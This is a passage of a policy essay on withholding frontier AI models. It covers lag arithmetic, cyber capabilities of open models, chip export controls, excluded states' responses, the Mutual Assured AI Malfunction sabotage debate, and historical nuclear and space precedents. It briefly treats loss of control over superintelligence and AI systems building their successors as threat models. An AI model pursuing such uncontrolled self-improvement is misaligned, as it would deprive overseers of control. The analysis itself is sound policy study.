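Suppose outsiders trail the group by L months, and the group withholds a finished model for H months. If the outsiders publish their own version as soon as they have it, the world gets the capability after H or L months, whichever is shorter. A 12-month hold with a four-month lag therefore delays the capability by four months. For the other eight months, the hold restrains only the members, and their customers can switch to the outsiders' model. With an eight-month lag, the same hold would delay the capability by eight months. Extending the hold to 24 months would not increase the delay in either case.

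The American interventions of June 2026, the ban on Fable 5 and the delay of GPT-5.6, each ended within three weeks, far short of this limit.

The lag, L, depends on who belongs to the group. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to its partners in April 2026, but OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 the same month, and AISI counts both among the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen. GPT-5.5 came with safeguards that an open model would lack. Still, a company that acts alone may hold back a capability for only weeks, and a lag of several months requires every leading American developer to take part.

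The calculation also treats the lag, L, as fixed, although a hold may lengthen it. The testers measured these lags while outsiders could buy access to most leading models and learn from their answers, which they can't do with a model that nobody sells. The world might also wait longer than L if outsiders kept their own model private. But outsiders might catch up sooner on a particular dangerous ability than they do on average.

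Amodei similarly argues that democracies can slow development itself only by as much as they lead China, since Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. Holding back releases carries less of this risk, because a developer can keep training better models in private, though it loses sales. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, quotes Amodei's argument in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. If no lead is ever enough, the United States could keep trying to lengthen L without ever using the time to slow down.

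### What defenders can do in a few months

AISI describes the lag as "preparation time" for defenders who can use the closed models. There are signs that defenders used this time in 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a spike in disclosed software flaws after Mythos appeared, and treats the spike as a sign that AI is finding flaws at scale.

The number of disclosures doesn't show how many flaws were fixed. The software's maker has to write and release a fix, and users can take years to install it. In 2021 researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, free software used inside many other programs. The next year, a US government review board concluded that vulnerable copies might remain in use for a decade or longer.

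Even publishing a fix can help attackers. Mozilla develops the Firefox browser in public, so anyone can read a security fix before users receive the update and work out where the flaw is. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. An attack needed only one click from the victim. Software makers therefore have to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, and to do so before open models get much better.

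Defenders gained some time on the hardest attacks. Kimi K3 came out about three months after Mythos Preview and still could not take full control through any of the 41 browser flaws. But the head start helps only defenders with access to Mythos, and European banks went without it for about two months of that time.

When open models catch up, more people gain the capability, with fewer safeguards and often at a lower price. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 to develop attacks in ten tasks, and it refused none of them. AISI estimated that a long attempt on the simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, $85 with comparable closed models, and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4 Pro.

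A delay of a few months may help less against biological weapons. Britain approved its first Covid-19 vaccine almost eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, longer than any lag in the table. The cyber results also don't measure how far open models trail in biology.

### Copying, theft and new investment

Outsiders can shorten L by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that many people believe Chinese companies made great progress this way, though several of the companies deny it. American developers have made copying harder by hiding their models' reasoning, and Anthropic also strengthened its defences against it in October 2026. The article estimates that the lag could grow to nine months if these measures work, but this is a guess.

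The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the model's poor results on attacks. This is plausible because distillation trains a model on another model's answers, and safeguards on commercial models block many answers about attacks. If so, outsiders may lag longer on the most dangerous abilities than on ordinary ones, as long as the safeguards hold.

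Theft would instead shrink L to the time it took to steal the withheld model's weights, because the thieves could skip the training and would need only enough chips to run the model. A longer hold gives them more time to try, and every partner that receives a copy of the weights is another place to steal them from.

Exclusion could also attract investment in rivals. Z.ai was worth $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and $65 billion in mid-July, according to CAISI, although its 2025 revenue was only $105 million. The rise shows that investors will pay for a Chinese alternative, though American restrictions may not have caused it. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is trying to move from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. Switching could slow a company down at first but make it harder to hold back later.

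### What chip controls have done to China

A group that can't usefully extend H can try to lengthen L by denying outsiders chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese models lag by less than the difference in compute would suggest. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much compute as China, while the ratio is about seven to one based on Epoch AI's figures on where chips end up. But 80,000 Hours also estimates that the best Chinese models lag by only six and a half months.

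Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index in January 2026, close to the 150 of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about eleven times as much computation to train, though its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed by a factor of three each year. At that rate, six months of progress would explain a factor of less than two. The rest of the difference could come from copying, unusually efficient methods, or benchmarks that overstate open models' abilities.

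The controls have probably held China back, but nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without them. Chinese companies have got around them, mostly by smuggling chips or renting them abroad. The best recent evidence that chips still matter is a Reuters report, cited by Tom's Hardware, that Z.ai has postponed releases because it lost access to rented chips. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes a Z.ai statement that the company built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and got every improvement from further training. A company short of chips might do this, but so might one that had found a cheap way to improve its models.

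### The chip rule of November 2026

The US Commerce Department issued a rule against such rentals on 15 November 2026, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026); other law firms give the date as 16 November. Exporters need a licence if they know advanced chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The rule applies worldwide and also covers companies from other restricted countries, such as Russia and Iran. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that chips already installed abroad can require new authorisation if their owner starts renting them to these companies.

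The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is small by the standards of frontier companies, but at the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for an H100, 750 of them could do the computation behind Kimi K2.5 in about three months. Developing a model also takes many experiments besides the final training run, and newer models may need more computation. The rule would therefore do more harm to a company trying to lead than to one content to follow. The limit applies to one data centre or several linked ones, so a company might also try to avoid it by spreading its rentals across unlinked data centres.

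Data centres that already serve these customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that officials will decide each application individually, so the rule is not a complete ban. The rule may also be open to a legal challenge. The department used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and it had supported a bill to extend its authority, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the department thought it needed new legislation.

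The same rule formally removes the January 2025 export control on model weights, which nobody enforced, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The United States thus tightened its controls on the chips that outsiders train with while dropping a rule on finished models. Chip controls can't replace such a rule, because they work slowly and affect a whole country's industry. If the group learned that an outsider was about to publish a dangerous model, denying new chips would not stop it, since the outsider would already have trained the model.

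### Pax Silica

The United States also wants other countries to help it protect the supply of chips. It launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel. The State Department said the group was meant to reduce dependence on suppliers who could use that dependence as leverage, not to isolate any country.

On 15 November 2026 these six countries, together with Britain, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. It covers sensitive technology, including the materials and knowledge needed to make it, and critical infrastructure such as ports, energy and computer networks. According to VOA, the signatories promise to cooperate against the theft and smuggling of AI technology that could threaten national security, and call for coordinated action against economic coercion.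 A News reports that they will also set up working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains and security.

If the members keep these promises, they could lengthen L by making it harder to smuggle chips or steal models. But they don't control the whole supply chain, because neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands, both essential to making advanced chips, was among the ten signatories. The Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week, according to a Financial Times report that A News cites.

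Membership also has limited benefits. The chip rule issued at the same time requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, with some exceptions, even though both had just signed the declaration. The reported terms also give members no say over the release of a model, even one trained on the chips they help to protect.

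## What can an excluded state do, from asking for a seat to using force?

States excluded from a closed group can respond in at least eight ways, listed here from least to most hostile. They can also combine these responses, for example by asking for a seat while funding their own model.

| Response | What the state does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | Accepts the group's conditions and uses what it gets | Some confidence that access will last |
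| Seek admission | Asks for a seat and a vote | A published entry standard, or something that members want |
| Bargain | Offers or withholds its market, minerals or factory output | Control of something that members can't easily replace |
| Build | Trains its own model, alone or with partners | Compute, engineers and years of funding |
| Adopt a rival's models | Moves its users to models from outside the group | A good enough alternative |
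| Found a rival body | Sets up another institution with like-minded states | Partners, ideally including one with strong models |
| Copy or steal | Trains on the answers of the group's models, or takes their weights | Access to the models, or spies |
| Threaten or use force | Sabotages or attacks the group's AI projects | Good intelligence, the means to strike and a willingness to risk retaliation |

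The order is approximate, because how hostile a response looks depends on what the group wants to prevent. A group that sells models would see a Brazilian frontier model as ordinary competition, but a group that wants to stop all progress towards superintelligence would see it as a threat. In a post about its draft treaty, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) writes that the treaty's members would respond to a project heading for superintelligence first with sanctions, then with cyber operations, and finally by seizing or disabling the hardware.

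### Leaving, complaining and bargaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to an organisation that serves them badly by leaving (exit) or by complaining and trying to change it (voice). An excluded state has no vote, so its voice is weak unless the group believes the state could go elsewhere. In *Contested multilateralism* (2014), Morse and Keohane repeat Hirschman's observation that the prospect of exit can strengthen voice, and add that states often withdraw only part of their support. A government might, for example, keep the group's models out of its ministries but let companies use them.

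Hirschman also warned that easy exit can weaken voice, because the customers who care most about quality leave first. In AI, the states best able to leave are those with money and good engineers. If they leave, the remaining states are too dependent to complain, and the group may mistake their silence for approval.

A state can gain influence by withholding something the members need. In October 2025 China announced broad export controls on rare earths, which are metals used in magnets and some chipmaking equipment. Ten days earlier, the United States had extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Both governments suspended these measures for a year in November. But China processes about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, and few states have comparable control over the supply of anything. Using such leverage also encourages the other side to find new suppliers,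 which is one purpose of Pax Silica. A large market gives a state leverage too, but the EU would hurt its own customers if it shut out American AI services.

### When does it pay to accept the group's terms?

A simple rule describes a state that must choose between the group's models and an alternative. Let A be the value of full access to the group's models, q the chance that access lasts, and S the cost of the group's conditions, such as admitting inspectors. The alternative is the state's own model or a rival's, which supplies a share r of A and costs K. The state accepts the group's terms if

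qA − S > rA − K.

Suppose A is 100, S is 5, r is 0.6 and K is 20. If q is 0.9, accepting is worth 85 and the alternative is worth 40, so the state accepts. If q is 0.4, accepting is worth only 35, so the state leaves. The two choices are worth the same when q is 0.45.

Under this rule, good open models make a closed group's position harder. If the alternative supplied 80% of the value instead of 60%, the state would accept only if q were above 0.65. The group can also increase the penalties for leaving. Besides denying chips to states outside its treaty, MIRI would restrict their access to raw materials and ban imports of their AI services. If such penalties raised K from 20 to 50, with r back at 0.6, the state would accept at any q above 0.15, so it could comply even if it hardly trusted the group.

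One sudden cut-off can change the state's choice, because it is evidence about how reliable the group is. Suppose the state is 90% sure that the group is reliable. Access has a 98% chance of lasting if the group is reliable and a 20% chance if it isn't, so the state puts q, the overall chance that access lasts, at about 0.90. A reliable group would rarely cut anyone off, so after a cut-off the state should be only 18% sure that the group is reliable. Its estimate of q falls to 0.34, and it leaves. A state that sees this happen to a similar country may draw the same conclusion. The group can repair some of the damage by restoring access quickly and explaining what happened.

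Winning a state back is harder than keeping it. If the state has already spent K on an alternative, that money no longer affects its choice, and the state will return only if q rises above 0.65. Rebuilding trust to 0.6 would not win the state back, although that much trust would have been enough to keep it.

The state may also be able to pay for both, using the group's models while access lasts and the alternative if it ends. When q is 0.4, having both is worth 51, more than either alone. With these numbers, having both is best when q is between about 0.13 and 0.67. A group that wants exclusive loyalty therefore has to demand it, for instance by making members give up rivals' models, and that demand raises S.

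The rule leaves out status, fear and domestic politics. A government may pay for a national model that performs poorly because it doesn't want to look like another country's client. Its voters may punish it for accepting foreign conditions, or its companies may lobby against joining because staying out lets them undercut competitors who have to follow the group's rules. Fear matters most for great powers. The rule covers only what a state gains from a model, but a state may care more about what a rival could do to it with a better one.

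### Using one institution against another

Excluded states can also challenge a closed group through another institution, a strategy Morse and Keohane call contested multilateralism. They either take the issue to an existing body that suits them better or found a new one. To succeed, they need an outside option, an alternative that serves their interests and they can credibly threaten to use. If the threat is credible and no powerful insider objects, the original institution usually adapts. Conflict becomes likely when the insiders don't believe the threat or one of them vetoes the change. A council of two members, each with a veto, would be especially prone to such conflict.

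Moving an issue from one international institution to another often favours strong states. In the 1980s, rich countries wanted stricter patent rules, but developing countries resisted them in the World Intellectual Property Organization, where each country has one vote, so the rich countries moved the issue to global trade talks. In 1994, developing countries had to accept an agreement on intellectual property or lose the benefits of lower tariffs. Excluded states could do the reverse by taking AI releases to the UN General Assembly, where they have a majority, but a resolution would not give them a model.

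Another of Morse and Keohane's cases is more encouraging for outsiders. The UN Security Council kept a list of people linked to al-Qaeda, and every member state had to freeze their assets. The people on the list got no proper hearing, and complaints from Sweden and other countries achieved little. Then in 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the EU law that froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi on the list. The next year the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal. In 2011 it decided that a name would be removed if the ombudsperson recommended it, unless the committee in charge agreed by consensus to overrule her. By 2013 this procedure had led to 26 removals and only three refusals.

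The court had leverage because the Council needed European governments to freeze the money. A closed group that bans chip exports would likewise need customs officers and courts in many countries, and any of them could refuse. A group that only hosts a model on its own servers doesn't need such help.

Founding a rival body costs money and makes cooperation harder in the short run. *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* argues that founders show they are serious by accepting these losses, which can lead to an accommodation between the two bodies later. China is promoting its own new AI body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). A rival AI body is a stronger threat if one of its members can supply good models, because the other members can then switch to them.

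### Copying and theft

American developers have repeatedly accused Chinese companies of copying their models through distillation. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accused. Even if they are right, they don't show that the Chinese government ordered the copying.

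It is also unclear how far exclusion caused the copying. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so a Chinese company that wanted Claude's answers had to use a disguised account or a middleman. But distillation is a cheap way to improve a model, so companies might still copy Claude even if they had normal access.

If the group gives nobody access to a model, outsiders can't distil it and have to steal either the model or the knowledge behind it. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had taken documents about the company's AI chips and data centres. The documents could help a rival build its own systems but didn't contain a finished model. A state caught stealing would probably lose its chance of admission, so theft makes most sense for a state that doesn't expect to be admitted.

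### The argument that rivals would use sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) made the best-known argument about force in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The three expect great powers to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the others through AI. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

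Their argument is about superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone had such a system might use it to invent weapons that could disarm everyone else. If it lost control of the system, other countries would be in danger too. Its rivals would therefore fear for their survival whether the project succeeded or failed, and they couldn't rely on a promise of peaceful use. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that AI projects are easy to damage, because they need huge data centres that are difficult to put underground, most developers' security is lax, and the chip supply chain is fragile. If every state expects its rivals to exploit these weaknesses, covertly at first and by physical attack as a last resort, none will make a bid for dominance.

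Under MAIM, states threaten to stop a rival's AI project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja would aim the threat mainly at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human researchers. Refusing to sell a model would not count as such a recursion. But if a closed group withheld its best models for a year and used them for its own research, outsiders without inspection rights could hardly distinguish this from a bid for dominance. A long hold could therefore provoke fears that a short one would not.

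Few excluded states could act on such fears. China could, and perhaps Russia, though its AI industry is weak. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country in Russia's position might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that mutual threats of sabotage may be the default outcome, and lists three precedents: the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. North Korea got nuclear weapons despite the sabotage. In all three cases, the attackers had nuclear weapons or were working on them, and the target was trying to get them. The cases are therefore better evidence that a closed group would sabotage outsiders than that outsiders would sabotage the group.

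### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that states could see a bid for dominance coming. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold warns that rivals can't observe each other's progress well and that a sudden jump in capability could surprise them. A state might then strike a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their strategy, and that states should add inspections and other verification. The reply is fair, but poor visibility does more harm to a strategy that relies on attacking at the right moment.

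Another objection, made in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), is that the proposed limits are unclear and impossible to monitor. David Abecassis of MIRI argues that a recursion could finish in days or weeks, too quickly for rivals to react. Hendrycks and Khoja think it would take months to years and that vague limits can work. They point out that the United States has never specified which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down its power grid. But everyone would notice a blackout, whereas a recursion could happen inside a data centre without outsiders knowing.

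The threat of sabotage may also fail to deter. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary for the research organisation RAND, argues that a state which stops its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so a state might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this argument and reply that defending the project would be expensive and slow it down, and that a state which ignored repeated warnings would reveal its intentions.

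Michael Mazarr develops the criticism in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He thinks neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He also thinks each side's intelligence about the other would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and that constant suspicion could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He and Hendrycks and Khoja disagree partly about how much damage a saboteur would have to do. Hendrycks and Khoja think smaller attacks would be enough, at least while security remains weak.

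### Should AI projects be easy to attack?

Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals see it as an escalation. They argue that if each side can stop the other, neither needs to panic. Mazarr, by contrast, would have the United States hide, disperse and defend its AI systems so that nobody could expect to gain from striking first. He argues that peace in the Cold War depended on both sides being able to retaliate after an attack, and that MAIM mistakenly relies on leaving AI projects open to attack.

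*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if developers learned to resist cyberattacks and covert sabotage, rivals could threaten only missile strikes, which would be far more dangerous. This is a serious problem for a closed group that holds back a model, because the measures it needs to protect the weights from theft would often prevent sabotage too.

Mazarr proposes instead that states formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, gather better intelligence, keep investing in AI and build societies that can withstand attacks and accidents. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience, including countermeasures against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Neither strategy requires a state to recognise the decisive moment in a rival's programme.

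Mazarr's argument does not depend on that moment, because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no sudden step that leaves a rival helpless. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, likewise sees much hype in claims about AI's effect on deterrence. Gradual progress would give an excluded great power time to catch up or negotiate, and little reason to attack. But if AI research can suddenly accelerate itself, states may break promises of restraint for fear of acting too late. The argument about sabotage therefore depends heavily on a forecast of AI progress that neither side can prove.

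### What war games and models have found

Intelligence Rising is a war game about the future of AI in which teams usually play governments, such as China and the United States, and leading technology companies. Its developers drew their conclusions from the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games. Governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes used military action to stop the leader from deploying a radically transformative system, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025). The developers also concluded that disrupting the supply of chips slowed AI without stopping it and made the world less stable, which should concern a group that relies on chip controls.

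These results show that intelligent people find a military response plausible, but they don't measure how likely it is. Players don't have to live with the consequences of a war, and they are under pressure to act within a few hours. According to the developers' summary, governments that fell behind "sometimes" responded militarily, so others in that position chose something else.

RAND ran a series of exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that the advice depended on how much time participants thought the government had, which in turn depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who believed AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response,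 which would have required bypassing normal government procedures. The participants took the American side, so the exercises are only indirect evidence of how an excluded state would act. But they suggest that a group that boasts of a decisive lead could make outsiders more aggressive.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses game theory to model a race between the United States and China. He starts with a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, yet each does better by sabotaging the other. To illustrate with invented numbers, each country might get 10 if neither sabotages the other and 4 if both do. If only one does, it gets 12 and the other gets 2. Each country therefore does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does, and both end up with 4. In Root's model, the prospect of decisive new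 weapons, the possibility of a first strike and repeated rounds all make the situation worse, although repetition helps players cooperate in many other models.

Root also finds that dangers common to both countries, such as misuse or loss of control, could make cooperation possible. In the invented example, suppose each act of sabotage raises the risk of an accident, which lowers both countries' expected payoffs by 3. A country that sabotages a peaceful rival now gets 9 instead of 12, less than the 10 it gets by cooperating. If the rival sabotages it, the country gets −2 by retaliating and −1 by holding back. Each country therefore does better by avoiding sabotage, whatever the other does. This result depends on whether their leaders believe the danger is real, and a closed group that keeps its test results secret gives the other side little reason to believe it.

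## What did states shut out of earlier technology groups do?

Since 1946, governments have kept rivals, and sometimes friendly states, away from nuclear weapons, rocket engines and space stations. In the best-known cases, the excluded state built its own substitute, which took from about three to 22 years. Other states gave up under pressure, but their cases are much less well known.

### Britain and the Soviet Union after 1946

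Britain had good reason to expect the United States to share the atomic bomb with it. Britain started the first project to design one in 1941, and its scientists later joined the American effort, the Manhattan Project. In September 1944 Churchill and Roosevelt secretly agreed that the two countries would keep cooperating after the war. Almost no members of Congress knew about this agreement when they passed the Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The act made it illegal to share information about nuclear weapons with any foreign country, including Britain.

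British ministers decided in January 1947 to build a bomb. Margaret Gowing, the programme's official historian, described the decision as almost instinctive, based on a feeling that a great power had to have such a weapon. Britain might therefore have built one even if the Americans had kept sharing, though perhaps with less urgency. Britain also bargained: in January 1948 it gave up its right to be consulted before the United States used a nuclear weapon, along with its share of uranium ore from the Congo for two years, in exchange for limited technical information. Talks on closer cooperation collapsed in February 1950, when British police arrested the physicist Klaus Fuchs for passing secrets to Moscow.

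Britain tested its bomb on 3 October 1952. Four weeks later the United States set off its first hydrogen bomb, and Britain didn't successfully test one until November 1957. Congress amended the act the next summer, and the two governments signed an agreement on nuclear cooperation on 3 July 1958. The amended law allowed the closest sharing only with allies that had already made "substantial progress" on nuclear weapons, and only Britain qualified. In effect, the United States rewarded Britain for building what the old law had tried to keep from it. The Soviet Union's launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957 also contributed to the change, by making the United States keener to pool resources.

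The Soviet Union refused to join a body that would have had authority over it. In June 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed an international agency that would own or control all dangerous nuclear activity and inspect every country. No state could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would destroy its own bombs only once the system worked. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. It also expected to be outvoted, since only two of the twelve members of the UN commission that debated the plan, itself and Poland, had communist governments. On 30 December 1946 the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with those two abstaining. The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, and the plan never took effect.

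The Soviet Union first tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, less than three years after the vote. But Soviet scientists had started work during the war, and Stalin had greatly expanded the project in August 1945. The bomb was a close copy of the American design that Fuchs had passed on. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway cites estimates that without spying the test would have come in 1951 or 1952. The CIA had thought mid-1953 the most likely date for the first test. Even a group with an exceptional lead can misjudge how long that lead will last.

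### A nuclear club formed in secret

India exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The United States had provided the heavy water that the reactor needed. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had also been "lousy", according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). His advisers offered him a choice between a large, well-publicised conference on nuclear exports and a quiet meeting of the most advanced exporters. He chose the quiet meeting, probably because it would be easier to manage.

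The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan founded what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Elliott and Lodal's memorandum to Kissinger, *Follow-on Nuclear Suppliers Conference*, described confidential talks among the seven in London on 23 April 1975. *Guidelines for nuclear transfers, the Nuclear Suppliers' Group* (2010) dates the group's beginning to February 1975, whereas NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* puts the first meeting in November of that year.

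France was reluctant to join. It had refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its diplomats feared that countries without a nuclear industry would see France as part of a "cartel". But Japan and West Germany were unlikely to join without France, so Kissinger promised that the group would decide by consensus. As a result, the guidelines of 1975 were weak. They asked exporters to show restraint with the most sensitive technology and to require international inspections of listed exports, but they didn't require buyers to open all their nuclear sites to inspectors, a requirement France opposed. The American official George Vest judged that the guidelines closed many loopholes but could not stop a country from developing weapons technology by itself.

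By September 1977 the group had 15 members and was close to breaking up. Before that month's meeting, France threatened not to take an active part in future meetings and the Soviet Union threatened to leave because it thought the group hopeless, according to a confidential State Department telegram, *Nuclear Suppliers Meeting* (1977). American diplomats insisted that new members could join only if every existing member agreed, to stop anyone from "adding members who would oppose improvements in the guidelines".

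The members decided at this meeting to publish the guidelines, and the text appeared in early 1978. According to the telegram, publication would help answer criticism of the group as a "secret cartel", whose decisions outsiders may well have imagined to be stricter than they were. Some members, such as Sweden and the Netherlands, were also uneasy about the secrecy.

Developing countries took their protest to the UN General Assembly, which adopted a resolution in December 1977 affirming every state's right to develop peaceful nuclear technology. The resolution led to a UN conference on nuclear cooperation, which didn't meet until 1987 and failed to agree on principles. No country got a reactor as a result of the protest, though it may have hurt the suppliers' reputation.

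Argentina and Brazil responded by developing their own ways to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the kind of atom that sustains a chain reaction. A plant that makes reactor fuel this way can also make material for a bomb. Argentina started work on a secret enrichment plant in 1978, the year the United States tightened its conditions for nuclear exports, and announced in November 1983 that it had succeeded. Brazil had signed a deal with West Germany in 1975 that included enrichment technology, but the German method worked poorly. The Brazilian navy started its own secret programme around 1979, and the government announced in September 1987 that Brazil could enrich uranium. Both countries had military governments when they began and distrusted each other, so foreign restrictions were only one motive.

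Neither Argentina nor Brazil built a bomb. After civilian governments took over, the two countries let each other visit their secret plants, and in 1991 they created a joint inspection agency. Argentina joined the suppliers' group in 1994 and Brazil in 1996. An Argentine diplomat, Gustavo Zlauvinen, now chairs the group.

India's exclusion lasted longer. Canada withdrew its help from a half-finished reactor in Rajasthan, and Indian engineers completed it themselves by 1981. The suppliers' group stopped meeting after 1978 and did not resume until the Gulf War exposed Iraq's secret nuclear programme. It then agreed to require inspections of all a buyer's nuclear sites, which India refused. India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. But in September 2008 the group exempted India from the inspection requirement at the request of the United States, which wanted India as a partner and customer.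 According to the National Security Archive, this exception for a state that never joined the treaty still causes problems for the nonproliferation regime.

The exemption gave India access to foreign reactors and fuel but no vote. India applied for membership in May 2016, and the United States wanted it admitted. China objected that India had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and other members had doubts too. Because new members need unanimous approval, a rule American diplomats had defended in 1977 to keep out obstructive members, China's objection was enough to block India.

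### Rocket engines and a space station

The Missile Technology Control Regime, which seven rich democracies founded in 1987, is an informal agreement to limit exports of missiles and their parts. India had no part in writing it. In January 1991 India agreed to buy cryogenic rocket engines, and the technology to make more, from the Soviet agency Glavkosmos. These engines burn very cold liquid hydrogen and can lift heavy satellites, but they are poorly suited to missiles because crews must fuel them shortly before launch. Many Indians suspected that Washington opposed the sale to protect American launch companies. American officials said the technology could still help a missile programme.

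The United States imposed two years of sanctions on the Russian and Indian space agencies in May 1992. Russia, which had taken over the contract as supplier, gave way in July 1993 because it needed American goodwill to enter the commercial launch market. Soon afterwards it became a partner in the International Space Station. India got seven finished engines but not the technology, and carried on despite the pressure.

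India first flew one of the Russian engines in April 2001. Its own engine failed in April 2010 and succeeded on 5 January 2014, almost 22 years after the sanctions. The delay cost India money, because for most of that time it paid foreign companies to launch its heaviest communications satellites. The delay didn't keep India from building long-range missiles, which used other engines. When India joined the missile regime in June 2016, it already had much of the technology that the regime was meant to contain.

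In the last case, a US law removed an alternative to China's space station but did not cause China to build it. China had approved its human spaceflight programme in 1992 and the station itself in 2010. In April 2011 Congress barred NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China without special clearance. The rule, known as the Wolf Amendment, has been part of NASA's budget law ever since. China launched the core of its Tiangong station on 29 April 2021 and completed the planned three modules in late 2022. Earlier exclusion may have mattered more, since a Chinese official said in 2007 that his country hoped to join the International Space Station, and the United States did not let it in.

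China also opened its station to others. In 2019, it and the UN's space office selected nine experiments from institutions in 17 countries. So an excluded state that succeeds can offer other outsiders something the original group doesn't.

The table compares these cases with two in which the state gave up its programme.

| State | What it lost or stood to lose | Response | Time to a substitute | How it ended |
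|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | American nuclear secrets, 1946 | Built a bomb and bargained | 6 years; 11 for a hydrogen bomb | Cooperation resumed in 1958 |
| Soviet Union | Nothing it already had; it rejected foreign control, 1946 | Continued its own programme, with stolen designs | Under 3 years | Arms race, then joint limits on other states |
| Argentina | Enriched uranium and sensitive technology, 1970s | Secret enrichment | About 5 years | Joined the suppliers' group in 1994 |
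| Brazil | Sensitive technology, 1970s | Secret enrichment | About 8 years | Joined the suppliers' group in 1996 |
| India | Foreign reactors and fuel, 1974 | Finished reactors alone, later tested weapons | 7 years for the Rajasthan reactor | Exemption in 2008, still no seat |
| India | Russian engine technology, 1992–93 | Developed an engine | Almost 22 years | Joined the missile regime in 2016 |
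| China | NASA cooperation, 2011 | Continued with its own station | 10 years to the first module | Restriction still in force |
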